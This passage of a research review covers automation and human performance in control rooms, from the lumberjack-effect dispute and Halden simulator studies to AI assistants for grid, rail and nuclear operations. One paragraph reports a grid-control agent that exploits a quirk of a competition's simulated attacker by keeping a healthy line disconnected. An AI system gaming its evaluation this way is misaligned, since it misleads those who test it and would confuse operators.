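A control task has four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On the grid, SCADA covers the first stage and contingency analysis the second, but a person usually chooses the action. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes over a later stage or a larger part of any stage.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the prediction that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes performance worse when the automation fails. This is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They had tested the prediction in 2014 in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on tasks such as directing drones, controlling air traffic and running a process plant.

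Few of the experiments had usable effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs in which the more automated version ranked higher, minus the number in which it ranked lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Three versions make three pairs, so tau is +1 if the more automated version ranked higher in every pair, and +0.33 if it ranked lower in one and higher in the other two. Versions counted as tied if their results did not differ significantly.

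| Measure | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages went in the predicted direction (a negative figure for workload means that people felt less burdened). The evidence is much stronger for the benefit in routine operation than for the loss of performance after a breakdown. The researchers used one-sided tests, which are easier to pass because they consider only an effect in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-sided test, only the routine benefit would remain significant at the 5 percent level. The loss after a breakdown would narrowly miss it, with a p-value of about 0.06.

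The trade-off looked steepest where automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. Six experiments crossed that boundary, but only two measured performance after a breakdown, and their average tau was −0.90. The researchers therefore advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions where manual takeover is a serious concern. The advice may well be right, but two experiments are little evidence for so strong a correlation, and two of the meta-analysis researchers had co-written both.

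The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Wickens and colleagues later acknowledged that the shortage of real operators in realistic settings was an obvious drawback.

### Licensed crews at Halden

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on professionals. They used an experiment from the laboratory at Halden in Norway, where an international research project has a full-scope simulator that reproduces a whole nuclear plant. Licensed crews carried out test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. There was a manual condition and three with a computerised procedure system, each automating more of the work than the last. During the test a valve failed to close, much as one had at Three Mile Island.

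Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. The researchers did not find the expected effects on workload or on how crews handled the fault. They concluded that the model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not tested the model, which predicts what happens when the automation itself fails, for example when a procedure system suggests a wrong step. In the experiment, the valve failed but the procedure system kept working. When such a system is reliable, more automation should help operators handle faults better.

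This objection seems right, and Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier work supports it. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) included what appears to be the same experiment in a table with several others. They listed its performance result as routine performance and left the entry for performance after a breakdown blank. In the 2020 paper, they classified the result as failure performance and wrote that they had no measure of routine work.

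The two sides also disagreed about how to measure situation awareness. In the Halden questionnaire, operators judged how important various readings were in the plant's current state. Wickens and colleagues objected that operators can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The Three Mile Island crew would surely have judged the relief valve important, but they were wrong about its position. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that the questionnaire detected differences between scenarios and had worked well in another Halden experiment. Those results show that it measures something, though perhaps not what the lumberjack model predicts.

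The reported size of the effect is also doubtful. The 2018 slides give an F statistic, which compares the differences between versions with the random variation, for three results. The usual formula for the share of variation that the versions explain is here

3*F* / (3*F* + 63).

| Result | *F* | Reported effect size | Effect size from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of cooperation with the automation | 14.69 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
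| Ratings of being out of the loop | 5.12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Situation awareness | 2.68 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The formula reproduces two of the reported figures but not the one for situation awareness, possibly because of an error in the slides or a different kind of calculation. Either way, the result that most directly contradicts the lumberjack model only just reached statistical significance and may have been about a third of its stated size.

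Operators reported more difficulty with being out of the loop when automation was higher, which supports the lumberjack model. Jamieson and Skraaning marked the result as support in their slides but later gave it little weight because performance had not changed. Operators' ratings are a poor substitute for performance, but these were the only questions directly about the effect in dispute.

The experiment was also small, so its failure to find an effect on how crews handled the faulty valve is only weak evidence that no effect exists. Wickens and colleagues counted eight crews. If each crew tries two versions, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.15 standard deviations of the crews' differences, which is a very large effect. About 34 crews would be needed for the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

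### Earlier experiments in realistic settings

Jamieson and Skraaning did not rely on one experiment. Their 2018 table put two experiments on automated procedures beside the most realistic ones from the meta-analysis:

| Participants | Routine performance | Performance after a breakdown | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military staff directing drones | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military staff in futuristic scenarios | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
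| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots in a full simulator | +1 | Not measured | Not measured |
| First experiment on nuclear procedures | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second experiment on nuclear procedures | 0 | Not measured | +1 |

The figures in the table are values of tau. None of the five experiments that measured situation awareness found the predicted loss, and this is Jamieson and Skraaning's best evidence. The table has only two values for performance after a breakdown, both zero.

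One of those zeros comes from a 2002 experiment on a simulator belonging to EDF, the French electricity company. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. The table describes the participants as licensed operators, but another slide describes them as mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The published statistics suggest six participants if each tried all three versions, or 13 if each tried one, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

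In another Halden experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while the operators watched and helped when something failed. They had never worked with automation that ran a whole plant. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track, using performance scores, video, interviews and a button that an expert pressed when a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They classified 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of it, and specialists then examined the 17. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance did not occur. But the experiment had no group working with less automation, so it can't show whether these operators did better or worse than they would have with less.

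For a 1998 experiment, a team of experts sorted six realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the sorting by measuring how many automatic devices acted in each scenario, for how long, and how often operators took over from them manually. The results depended on the method of counting, and almost any classification was possible.

The laboratory results can be hard to apply to a real control room. In a student task, the experimenter decides what the automation does and can easily rank the versions by how much they automate. A control room contains hundreds of automatic devices at every stage, and an engineer may be unable to tell whether a new design has more automation than the old one or just a different kind.

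### Why students and operators may differ

A student who has practised an unfamiliar task for an hour has little to fall back on when an automated assistant fails, whereas a licensed operator knows the plant and can often work out the missing information from other readings. Crew members also check one another. If this knowledge and cross-checking protect operators from the effects of automation, the laboratory results exaggerate the danger to them, at least as long as they keep their skills.

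In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that simple and complex technical systems differ in kind, because the behaviour of complex systems emerges from interactions that nobody can predict from data on simple ones. They therefore prefer to build up design principles from studies of complex work. This argument also limits their own conclusions. If results don't carry over from a student task to a nuclear plant, it is hard to see why results from one simulated plant should carry over to a pipeline.

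A less radical explanation is noise. Realistic scenarios vary, crews have different habits, and few crews take part, so a real effect is harder to detect. The same effect could be present in both the laboratory and the simulator, but measured less precisely in the simulator. A test that could settle this would use licensed crews, make the procedure system itself give a wrong instruction, and ask the operators about the current values of the readings. It would also need several times as many crews as Halden used.

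### Automation that fails while working as designed

The dispute over the Halden valve raised the question of what an automation failure is. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, distinguishes two main kinds. In an elementary failure, the automation breaks because of a programming error, faulty hardware or lost power. In a systemic failure, the device may work as designed and still cause trouble. It may receive bad data, work against another automatic system, hide a faulty component, or meet conditions its designers did not expect.

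FirstEnergy's stalled alarm program was an elementary failure. The South Australian wind turbines behaved as their manufacturers intended, so their disconnection was a systemic failure. The closure of Fukushima's condenser valves fits both categories, since they closed by design after a loss of power.

The breakdowns in the 2014 meta-analysis were simpler, because the automated help stopped completely and participants had to do the task by hand. People usually notice when something stops, whereas a systemic failure can look like normal operation. Neither side of the lumberjack dispute has therefore tested the kind of failure that surprised the operators in South Australia and at Fukushima.

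Newer experiments at the Halden laboratory study how operators respond when automation fails to recognise a fault, and which kinds of support help them. A single operator runs a simulated small modular reactor, a compact type of plant, while its automation keeps working toward its set goals despite the fault. Automatic systems may also work against each other or hide the fault. IFE, the Norwegian institute that runs the laboratory, included a second such experiment in its programme for a May 2025 meeting (IFE, 2024). Its programme for October 2026 includes further talks on automation, one of them on the errors operators make when running several small reactors at once (IFE, 2025).

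Testing operators individually makes it easier to find enough participants, since a crew that would supply one result can supply three or four. But it is less realistic, because it removes the colleague who might notice what the operator missed. Such a colleague was crucial in Norman's fuel-leak incident.

### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Norman thought better feedback could keep the people supervising automation informed. Halden tested a version of this idea, called automation transparency, in which displays show what an automatic system is doing and why. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator.

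Two of the experiments concerned small automatic devices spread through the plant, such as controllers that hold a temperature or pressure steady, interlocks that block unsafe actions, protections that act when a reading passes a limit, and programs that start groups of components in sequence. Operators performed better when the displays showed what these devices were doing. In the third experiment, a computer carried out whole procedures, and its activity appeared on separate displays. Making this automation more visible did not bring the same benefit.

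One experiment that found no benefit doesn't prove that transparency fails for procedure automation, but there are plausible reasons why it might help less there than with interlocks. When an interlock blocks a command without any indication, the operator has to guess what happened, and a mark on the screen shows it immediately. Operators already know their procedures and can often follow the computer's progress from the plant's response. A separate display helps only when someone looks at it, and looking at it takes attention away from the plant.

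An experiment in shipping gave similarly mixed results. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload. But they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning, and that delay could matter in a fast emergency.

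*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) reviews tests of a model that US military researchers developed for deciding what an automated assistant should display. Task performance sometimes improved as the model predicted, but not always. The effects on workload were mostly weak, and the gains in situation awareness were small or absent. Designers also interpreted the model differently, so two displays assigned the same transparency level could contain different information. A failed prediction might therefore be due to a flaw in the model or only to one team's design.

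The review also found that engineers use "transparent" in two opposite senses. In control room research, a transparent system lets its operator see into it, while in some other fields, such as computer networking, it works so smoothly that its users don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues suggested the word "apparency" for the control room meaning.

The confusion can have serious consequences. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that could push the aircraft's nose down. Emails between its developers and the regulator show that the developers deliberately designed it to work without the pilots noticing. According to Skraaning, it worked as its designers intended and became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. Two of the aircraft crashed. Someone supervising a grid or a reactor could likewise be unaware of an automatic function until it causes a problem.

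### Experiments on responding to alarms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied how people respond to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Their 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and had an average age of 25. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23:

| Group | Unimportant alarms filtered out | Procedures on screen | AI advice |
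|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each group had one more feature than the one before, so comparing neighbouring groups isolates the effect of the added feature. The design can't show whether on-screen procedures would help people who still had to sort through every alarm, because no group had that combination.

The participants dealt with three faults. In the easiest, the automatic control of a tank's pressure failed, and they had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In the next, the main nitrogen supply failed and its backup started slowly. In the hardest, they faced a flood of alarms while the reactor was at risk of overheating. Only a field operator could repair the cooling fault, so the participants had to keep the reactor from shutting down for 18 minutes until the repair could be made.

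The last scenario resembles a real control room more closely than a puzzle with one right answer does. It also allows a direct test of alarm overload, because groups 1 and 2 face the same flood of alarms but only one group has a filter. With 23 people in each group, however, the researchers could reliably detect only a large difference, about 0.85 standard deviations or more.

Amazu and colleagues also tried to predict from participants' behaviour whether they would return the plant to a safe state. They recorded how soon participants switched to manual control, how long they took to respond, which plant diagrams and procedures they opened, and how they silenced and acknowledged alarms. Control room computers already store much of this information, though companies seldom analyse it. Some of these measures predicted the outcome in the statistical models.

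Such a prediction could warn a supervisor that an operator is struggling, without the need for an eye tracker or a cap of brain sensors. But some of the measures would be of little use during an emergency. In the pressure scenario, the response time ran from the fault until the participant's last adjustment of the valve, which can be identified only once the event is over. People who make that adjustment later also tend to recover the pressure later, so response time and recovery time are linked almost by definition. The time until the participant switches to manual control is more promising because it is available early.

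The scoring of performance has a similar weakness. The study rated participants "optimal" if their recovery times were in the fastest quarter, "good" if they were in the next quarter, and "poor" otherwise. A measure that predicts who will be slower than other students does not necessarily predict who will lose control of the plant. The study also ranked the physical consequences, from a safe plant to an imploded tank or an overheated reactor, and that ranking is a better guide to safety.

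Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework*, tried to predict operators' situation awareness. They took 11 influences on operators, such as training, stress and teamwork, from 212 reports of events at Chinese nuclear plants between 2007 and 2021, and combined them with simulator trials of a ruptured steam generator tube. Their model predicted operators' scores on a standard situation awareness questionnaire with an average error of 13.8 percent. Training quality and stress influenced its predictions most.

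Operators rate themselves on that questionnaire, so the model predicts how well informed they feel. Enbridge's staff felt well informed for most of the night at Marshall. The researchers also treated the absence of a significant difference between predicted and actual scores as agreement, but a small set of trials can easily miss a real difference. The model could help to identify weak training, but it has not been shown to detect an operator who is confidently wrong, which is the more dangerous case.

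### Turbine operators in Sweden

*A Conceptual Model for Analysis of Automation Usability Problems* (Andersson, 2010) draws on interviews with turbine operators at the Swedish nuclear plants Ringhals and Oskarshamn, and on time spent with them during ordinary shifts and simulator training. The automatic system that starts the turbine has three modes. In manual mode the operator does the work, in step mode the system goes through the start-up one step at a time, and in automatic mode it runs the sequence.

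Andersson separated problems caused by the amount of automation from those caused by its design. An operator may lose track because the machine does everything, or because the screen poorly presents a reasonable division of work. These problems need different remedies, and simply comparing more and less automation can confuse them. Bligård and Andersson compared two dialysis machines and found that the types of usability problem differed with the level of automation. They concluded that usability matters more as automation increases.

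At the Swedish plants, Andersson attributed the loss of manual skill to too little practice in both live operation and training. Evidence of this kind is needed to support Bainbridge's argument about skill, because it comes from people who had worked with the system for a long time. Andersson also traced the out-of-the-loop problem to causes at four levels of the organisation, so the interface was not the only cause. But the field study did not include a comparable plant where operators ran the turbine by hand, and it can't show how much worse the Swedish operators would have been in a real emergency.

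### How nuclear operators monitor a plant

In 2000, Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns published a study of how nuclear operators monitor a plant in normal operation, based on observations at two plants with different control rooms. The operators' real difficulty was finding the changes that mattered among many that did not. By contrast, in the popular image of the job and in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited, a person watches a still panel for a faint sign of trouble.

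The operators partly redesigned the control room as they worked. They silenced nuisance alarms so that a meaningful one would stand out, and created their own cues to draw attention to a reading they wanted to follow. The labels that operators had added to the panels at Three Mile Island, Oconee and Calvert Cliffs suggest that this was common.

Such habits complicate the laboratory findings. Students in an experiment have to use the display as given, while experienced operators can adjust it to suit the plant's condition. This may be one reason why licensed operators lose less awareness under automation. Because operators make these adjustments, a new digital control room could also remove cues that no designer knew existed. But an operator who silences an alarm that is usually false may miss a real one.

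Observers can describe these strategies but can't easily measure how well they work. Operators who know that someone is watching may also be more attentive than usual, and serious faults are so rare that an observer will probably never see one.

### Combining the methods

| Method | What it can show | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task with students | Whether a change in the automation causes a change in performance | Simple tasks and inexperienced people |
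| Full-scope simulator with licensed crews | Whether the effect appears among experts in realistic work | Few crews, so moderate effects go undetected |
| Observation and interviews at a plant | What operators do in practice, including habits nobody designed | No controlled comparison, and very few emergencies |

Regulators have started to link these methods. The NRC collects data from controlled experiments with licensed operators at Halden, from operators' training scenarios and from laboratory studies of novices. In its own programme, it first ran three large experiments in which novices did common control room tasks, then had formerly licensed operators do the same tasks on a full-scope simulator to check the findings. It has also used Korean data on licensed operators' errors in full-scope simulators, alongside a simpler American programme that the NRC says is meant to complement such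 studies.

Testing novices and licensed crews on the same task is a better way to settle the lumberjack dispute than another exchange of papers. If both groups give the same result, researchers can run many trials of rare faults with novices and save scarce licensed crews for a final check. If the results differ, the comparison will at least show for which kinds of task findings from novices do not carry over to licensed crews.

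Some findings recur across the methods. Automated assistance improved routine work for most student groups and for the participants at EDF. In the ratings at Halden, operators felt further from the process when a machine did more of it, and Andersson found the same problem in Sweden. Evidence that this feeling worsens performance in an emergency still comes mainly from students.

The evidence for showing operators what individual devices are doing is stronger, because it comes from two experiments with licensed crews. It also fits the accident at Fukushima, where the operators could not see that the condenser valves had closed.

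## AI assistants in control rooms

Designers can most easily show operators what an automatic device is doing when the device follows a fixed rule. The condenser valves at Fukushima closed when their leak detector lost power, and a designer could have printed that rule beside the valve lights. Engineers can't print such a rule for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody wrote its rules and there may be none short enough to print.

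### What changes when automation learns

Schrills and Franke contrast conventional automation, in which engineers write fixed rules for a narrow task, with AI systems that learn from data and may not give the same output every time. An operator can memorise a relay's trip setting and predict how it will behave, but can learn only from experience when a neural network tends to be right, and retraining may make that experience out of date.

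A language model that recommends opening a breaker can also explain why, but it generates the explanation like any other text, and the reasons it gives may not be what produced the recommendation. An operator who finds the reasons sound has a good argument for opening the breaker, but this doesn't show that the model's next recommendation will be good.

Errors are also harder to notice, because a wrong recommendation looks much like a right one, whereas a broken gauge often sticks or drops to zero. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from medicine, journalism and other fields and describes how fluent, confident output leads people to accept flawed conclusions. It also describes how people reject an accurate system after one visible mistake. FirstEnergy's operators had similarly given up on their contingency analysis program, though after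 years of trouble.

### A simulated grid with a limited budget of attention

Operators could rely on an imperfect assistant more safely if it warned them before it failed. Marot, Donnot and colleagues based a competition on this idea in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021). Several of them worked at RTE, which runs the French transmission grid.

Each entrant submitted an agent, a program that chooses actions step by step, to run a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks. Every five minutes, the agent could switch lines, rearrange the connections inside a substation or change the output of power plants. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day for two to eight hours, favouring heavily loaded lines. Any line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. The week ended in failure as soon as any customers lost supply.

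The agent could also send an alarm to an imaginary operator, naming one of three regions of the grid. Marot and colleagues represented the operator's attention as a budget that held at most 3 units and refilled at 1.5 units a day. Each alarm used 1 unit. If an agent used up the budget on minor problems, it had none left when the grid was about to collapse.

A week without failure earned 100 alarm points, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200. An alarm was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues reasoned that an operator needs time to study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is too unselective. The ideal was 35 minutes. If the agent failed after a valid alarm sent *m* minutes ahead, it earned

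100 × (1 − |35 − *m*| / 25) × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the alarm named the right region and 0.67 if it didn't. The alarm score made up 30 percent of the total, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

The published scores fit a slightly different formula, in which the fraction |35 − *m*| / 25 is squared. The winner once sent an alarm 45 minutes ahead for the wrong region. By the printed formula this would earn 40 points, but it received 56, which the squared version gives exactly. The squared formula also makes it possible to work out which alarms named the right region:

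| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed, out of 24 | 16 | 16 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Valid alarms for the right region | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 |
| Alarms sent per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little budget for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |

Only one of the nine valid alarms named the right region, while random guessing would have named about three correctly. Nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance, but they provide no evidence that the agents could locate the trouble.

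Most alarms did not precede a blackout. The winning agent sent roughly 80 alarms while keeping the grid running for about 132 simulated days, and about one in 16 gave valid notice of a failure. That is close to the 5 percent of true alarms in the earlier example of a detector for rare events. But an alarm without a subsequent blackout wasn't necessarily false, because the agent may have prevented the blackout after sending it. One alarm every day and a half is also few enough for an operator to investigate every one.

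Marot and colleagues then tested a simple alarm rule that sent a warning when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 scenarios when paired with an agent that never took any action, but in only 10 when paired with a much more capable agent. An improved rule, which simulated the loss of vulnerable lines in advance, raised these figures to 21 and 13. As in Bainbridge's argument about leftover tasks, the capable agent solved the easy problems itself, so the failures that remained were harder to anticipate.

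No people took part in the competition, so a blackout followed even when a program raised a valid alarm. The results show how well a program can anticipate its own failure, but not whether someone who hasn't been following the grid can take over with 35 minutes' notice. The winner's three failures without a valid alarm came no more than ten minutes after its last alarm. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

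RTE's (2023) scoring code for the 2023 edition included a component for trust. The 2026 edition scored only operating cost and the use of renewable energy, so it gave no reward for warning anyone. In *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026) report that their controller completed 189 of 208 test weeks on a larger network and failed in the other 19. It chose 99 percent of its actions within 0.77 seconds.

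Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller mostly uses optimisation and short simulations. When they added learned components, they found no detectable gain. The controller also exploits a quirk of the competition, in which the opponent attacks a region only if all of that region's vulnerable lines are in service. It therefore keeps one healthy line disconnected in each region. In 764 trial runs, switching this trick off raised the number of attacks from 62 to 2,378 and cut the completed weeks from 706 to 679. The team explains the trick and warns that a different attacker could take advantage of it. But an operator who saw the disconnected lines without that explanation would not know why the controller was keeping them out of service, even though it had no learned components.

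### AI4REALNET

AI4REALNET is a European research project on AI for electricity grids, railways and air traffic control. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about €4 million, and its partners include RTE and the grid operator TenneT. In *AINETUS*, project coordinator Bessa (2026) describes software that shows operators a live view of the network, a history of events, notifications of risks and suggestions they can adopt. Another tool is designed to predict when the AI agent will fail, which was the task in the 2021 competition. The project planned to combine these parts on a computer at RTE in April 2026.

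The project's published results come from testing software, not operators. Its report for the year to September 2025, in CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, lists 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, simulated cyberattacks, and protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust. It also describes an agent trained by imitation that outperformed agents trained by trial and error. Neither the report nor Bessa's slides from February 2026 include measurements of how operators performed. The 2026 grid competition, which carries the project's name, tested software controllers running without human operators.

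*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator, built by British air traffic researchers, in which qualified controllers can watch an AI agent direct traffic, question it, intervene and replay what happened. The simulator also uses scenarios that the regulator has certified, so researchers can't simply choose situations that suit their agent.

### Tools that summarise, advise or act

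Tools that search or summarise documents change what operators read, tools that advise change what they consider doing, and tools that act change the state of the equipment. Most of the tools that grid and railway companies described in 2025 and 2026 summarise, and a few advise.

The *2025 Year in Review* from California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, describes a pilot in which language models help manage requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. The supplier, the software company OATI, began by holding several months of listening sessions with more than 200 of the operator's staff, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*.

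By July 2026 the tool was in daily use. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that California ISO receives more than 700 requests a day across the region it coordinates, and that reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time, or three and a half minutes each. The software checks more than 500 next-day requests overnight in under eight minutes and flags anomalies, and human reviewers make the decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, which sells the software.

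The speed is impressive, but the number of faulty requests the software misses matters more, and Khuhro does not give it. GovTech reported that California ISO would set the criteria for the pilot's success, but Khuhro does not state those either. At a July 2026 panel, panellists who were asked how to test for missed events recommended comparing the tools with conventional methods and keeping people involved. Reviewers are a weaker safeguard, though, if they look mainly at requests the software has flagged.

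AI assistants are also commonly used to help with alarms. EPRI (2026), a US research institute for the electricity industry, demonstrated aLLarMa, which lets operators ask about alarms in plain English. They can search for voltage alarms, for example, or for "chattering" alarms that switch on and off repeatedly. The latest version also suggests basic actions. EPRI keeps the operational data separate from the language model and claims that its safeguards "eliminate hallucinations", meaning invented answers, but its presentation gives no test results to support this. Even if the model can't invent an alarm, it could misread a question and leave out the alarm that matters. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a similar tool from a US national laboratory.

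Other tools help engineers with work away from the live grid. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes AI agents that run simulations for a transmission company and summarise the results. It presents this as a first step and treats human oversight as a requirement.

Railways and public transport have gone further with advice. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe a pilot at the company that manages Germany's rail infrastructure. Existing software detected conflicts between trains, but dispatchers resolved them from experience. The new assistant recommends a solution on a display separate from the main control system. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes software that helps space transit vehicles. Because drivers may not fully comply with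 its recommendations, the research team trained the model with simulated drivers who waited for 50 to 100 percent of the recommended time.

Published work on AI for nuclear plants deals with tasks further from the controls. *Optimizing Information Automation Using a New Method Based on System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Joe, Hettinger and colleagues, 2023) proposes using AI to review condition logs, in which staff record problems at a plant. The researchers, several of them at Idaho National Laboratory, used Leveson's methods to study an incident in which an emergency diesel generator started unintentionally. They traced it partly to schedule pressure and poor coordination between departments. They also found that a typical maintenance organisation lacks some communication links, which better log review would not supply by itself.

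| Function | Example | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises or searches | Outage review at California ISO | Daily use |
| Summarises or searches | EPRI's aLLarMa | Demonstration |
| Advises | DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant | Pilot |
| Advises | Suggested actions in aLLarMa | Demonstration |
| Acts | Agents in the grid competitions | Simulation only |

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide to using AI securely with the computers that control physical equipment. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the guidance emphasises training staff to interpret AI output and to avoid relying on it too much.

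### People using AI advice

Most experiments on AI advice use short judgement tasks rather than the control of a changing process. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis designed to update itself as new experiments appear, distinguishes augmentation, in which a person with AI does better than a person alone, from synergy, in which the pair also does better than the AI alone. Augmentation depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. AI help improved people's performance by a wide margin when the AI was better, but not when the person was. People also gained more when they and the AI did different parts of the task, and when the AI gave explanations. The experiments differed in many other ways, so these patterns may not be causal.

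An AI's explanations may help only people who can find out whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did not, on average, outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone. People with AI did outperform the better of the two in experiments that combined explanations with feedback, but did worse in experiments that gave explanations without feedback.

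Control rooms provide little feedback on whether an assistant's advice was right. If an assistant recommends shifting power to protect a line, and the operator does so and nothing trips, the outcome doesn't show whether the line was ever in danger. A simulator can run the same situation again without the action, so simulator training with the assistant is more valuable than a long uneventful period of using it at work.

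The experiment closest to a control room is *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task* (2025), which Schrills and Franke cite from the *International Journal of Human-Computer Studies*. The main finding, stated in the title, makes sense given the South Australian blackout, in which operators needed to know the conditions under which the wind turbines would stop. But designers can describe only the weaknesses they know about, and one successful experiment can't show how much such explanations would help experienced operators.

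*Beyond Predictions* (2025) tested a similar idea on a classification task. People without AI help classified 78 percent of cases correctly. Others saw the AI's decision along with one of two kinds of information about its reliability. They scored 82.5 percent with one kind and 81.5 percent with the other, a modest gain of one or two more correct answers out of about 40. The cases did not change while people were thinking about them.

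People may also work differently just because they believe a teammate is an AI. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that had a supposed AI member, secretly controlled by a human expert. The all-human teams did better on the intermediate and hard versions of the task, but not significantly better on the easy one. The supposed AI's skill can't easily explain the difference, since an expert was controlling it. The study was small, and the p-value for the hard version was 0.049, so the result needs repeating. If it holds for control room crews, an assistant that performs well alone could still make a crew perform worse.

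### Language models as simulated crews

In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Three copies of the model played crew members of different rank and talked to one another as the plant's condition changed. At Three Mile Island, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the right decision, compared with 138 minutes in the historical record, by the researchers' count.

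The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers wrote each character's deference and response to stress into its instructions, and the plant followed the historical timeline. Another copy of the model, acting as a hidden moderator, privately corrected any character that recovered in a "historically implausible" way. The simulation also ended after 150 minutes, so any crew that stayed confused until near the end would have come close to the real delay. Even with this steering, the two simulations passed only 43.5 and 52.6 percent of their checks for resemblance to the real events.

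The simulated Three Mile Island crew is also inaccurate. It leaves out Frederick and Faust, who were at the panels, and gives the lowest rank to George Kunder, who was the plant's superintendent of technical support.

We can learn very little about how real crews behave from simulations like this, but they could help trainers write scenarios or suggest hypotheses to test on people. A fairer trial would remove the moderator and use unpublished simulator sessions with licensed crews, which the model can't have read about. The Davis-Besse incident could also test the method. That crew closed the valve after about 20 minutes, so a simulation in which closing it always takes more than two hours would fail.

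### Which failures AI could reduce and which it could add

The official investigations of the accidents described so far did not attribute any of them to AI. The table's entries are therefore judgements based on how the tools work and what went wrong in those accidents.

| Failure type | How AI could reduce it | How AI could add to it |
|---|---|---|
| False status | Flag readings that contradict each other | Describe a plant condition that no sensor has measured |
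| Silent loss | Notice that alarms or readings have stopped | Give worse advice after the plant changes, without crashing |
| Alarm overload | Group and rank alarms | Rank the important alarm too low |
| Unknown automatic behaviour | Search settings and manuals for conflicts | Advise or act by logic that operators can't inspect |
| Too little time | Find dangerous conditions earlier | Return control to people in the last few minutes |

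Reducing alarm overload is the most promising use for AI assistants in control rooms, and developers are already working on it. Like any detector, a learned filter can cut false alarms without missing more events only if it uses more evidence, for example by connecting the pressure drop, the station shutdown and the leak alarm at Marshall. Some alarms can be reduced without AI. Counting alarms by track circuit would have identified the few circuits behind most of the Washington Metro's alarms.

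AI could also find some conflicts between records. Software that compared companies' files might have found the mismatched emergency limits for the Sammis–Star line before the 2003 blackout. It would not have found the dip counters in South Australia's wind turbines, which AEMO's models left out.

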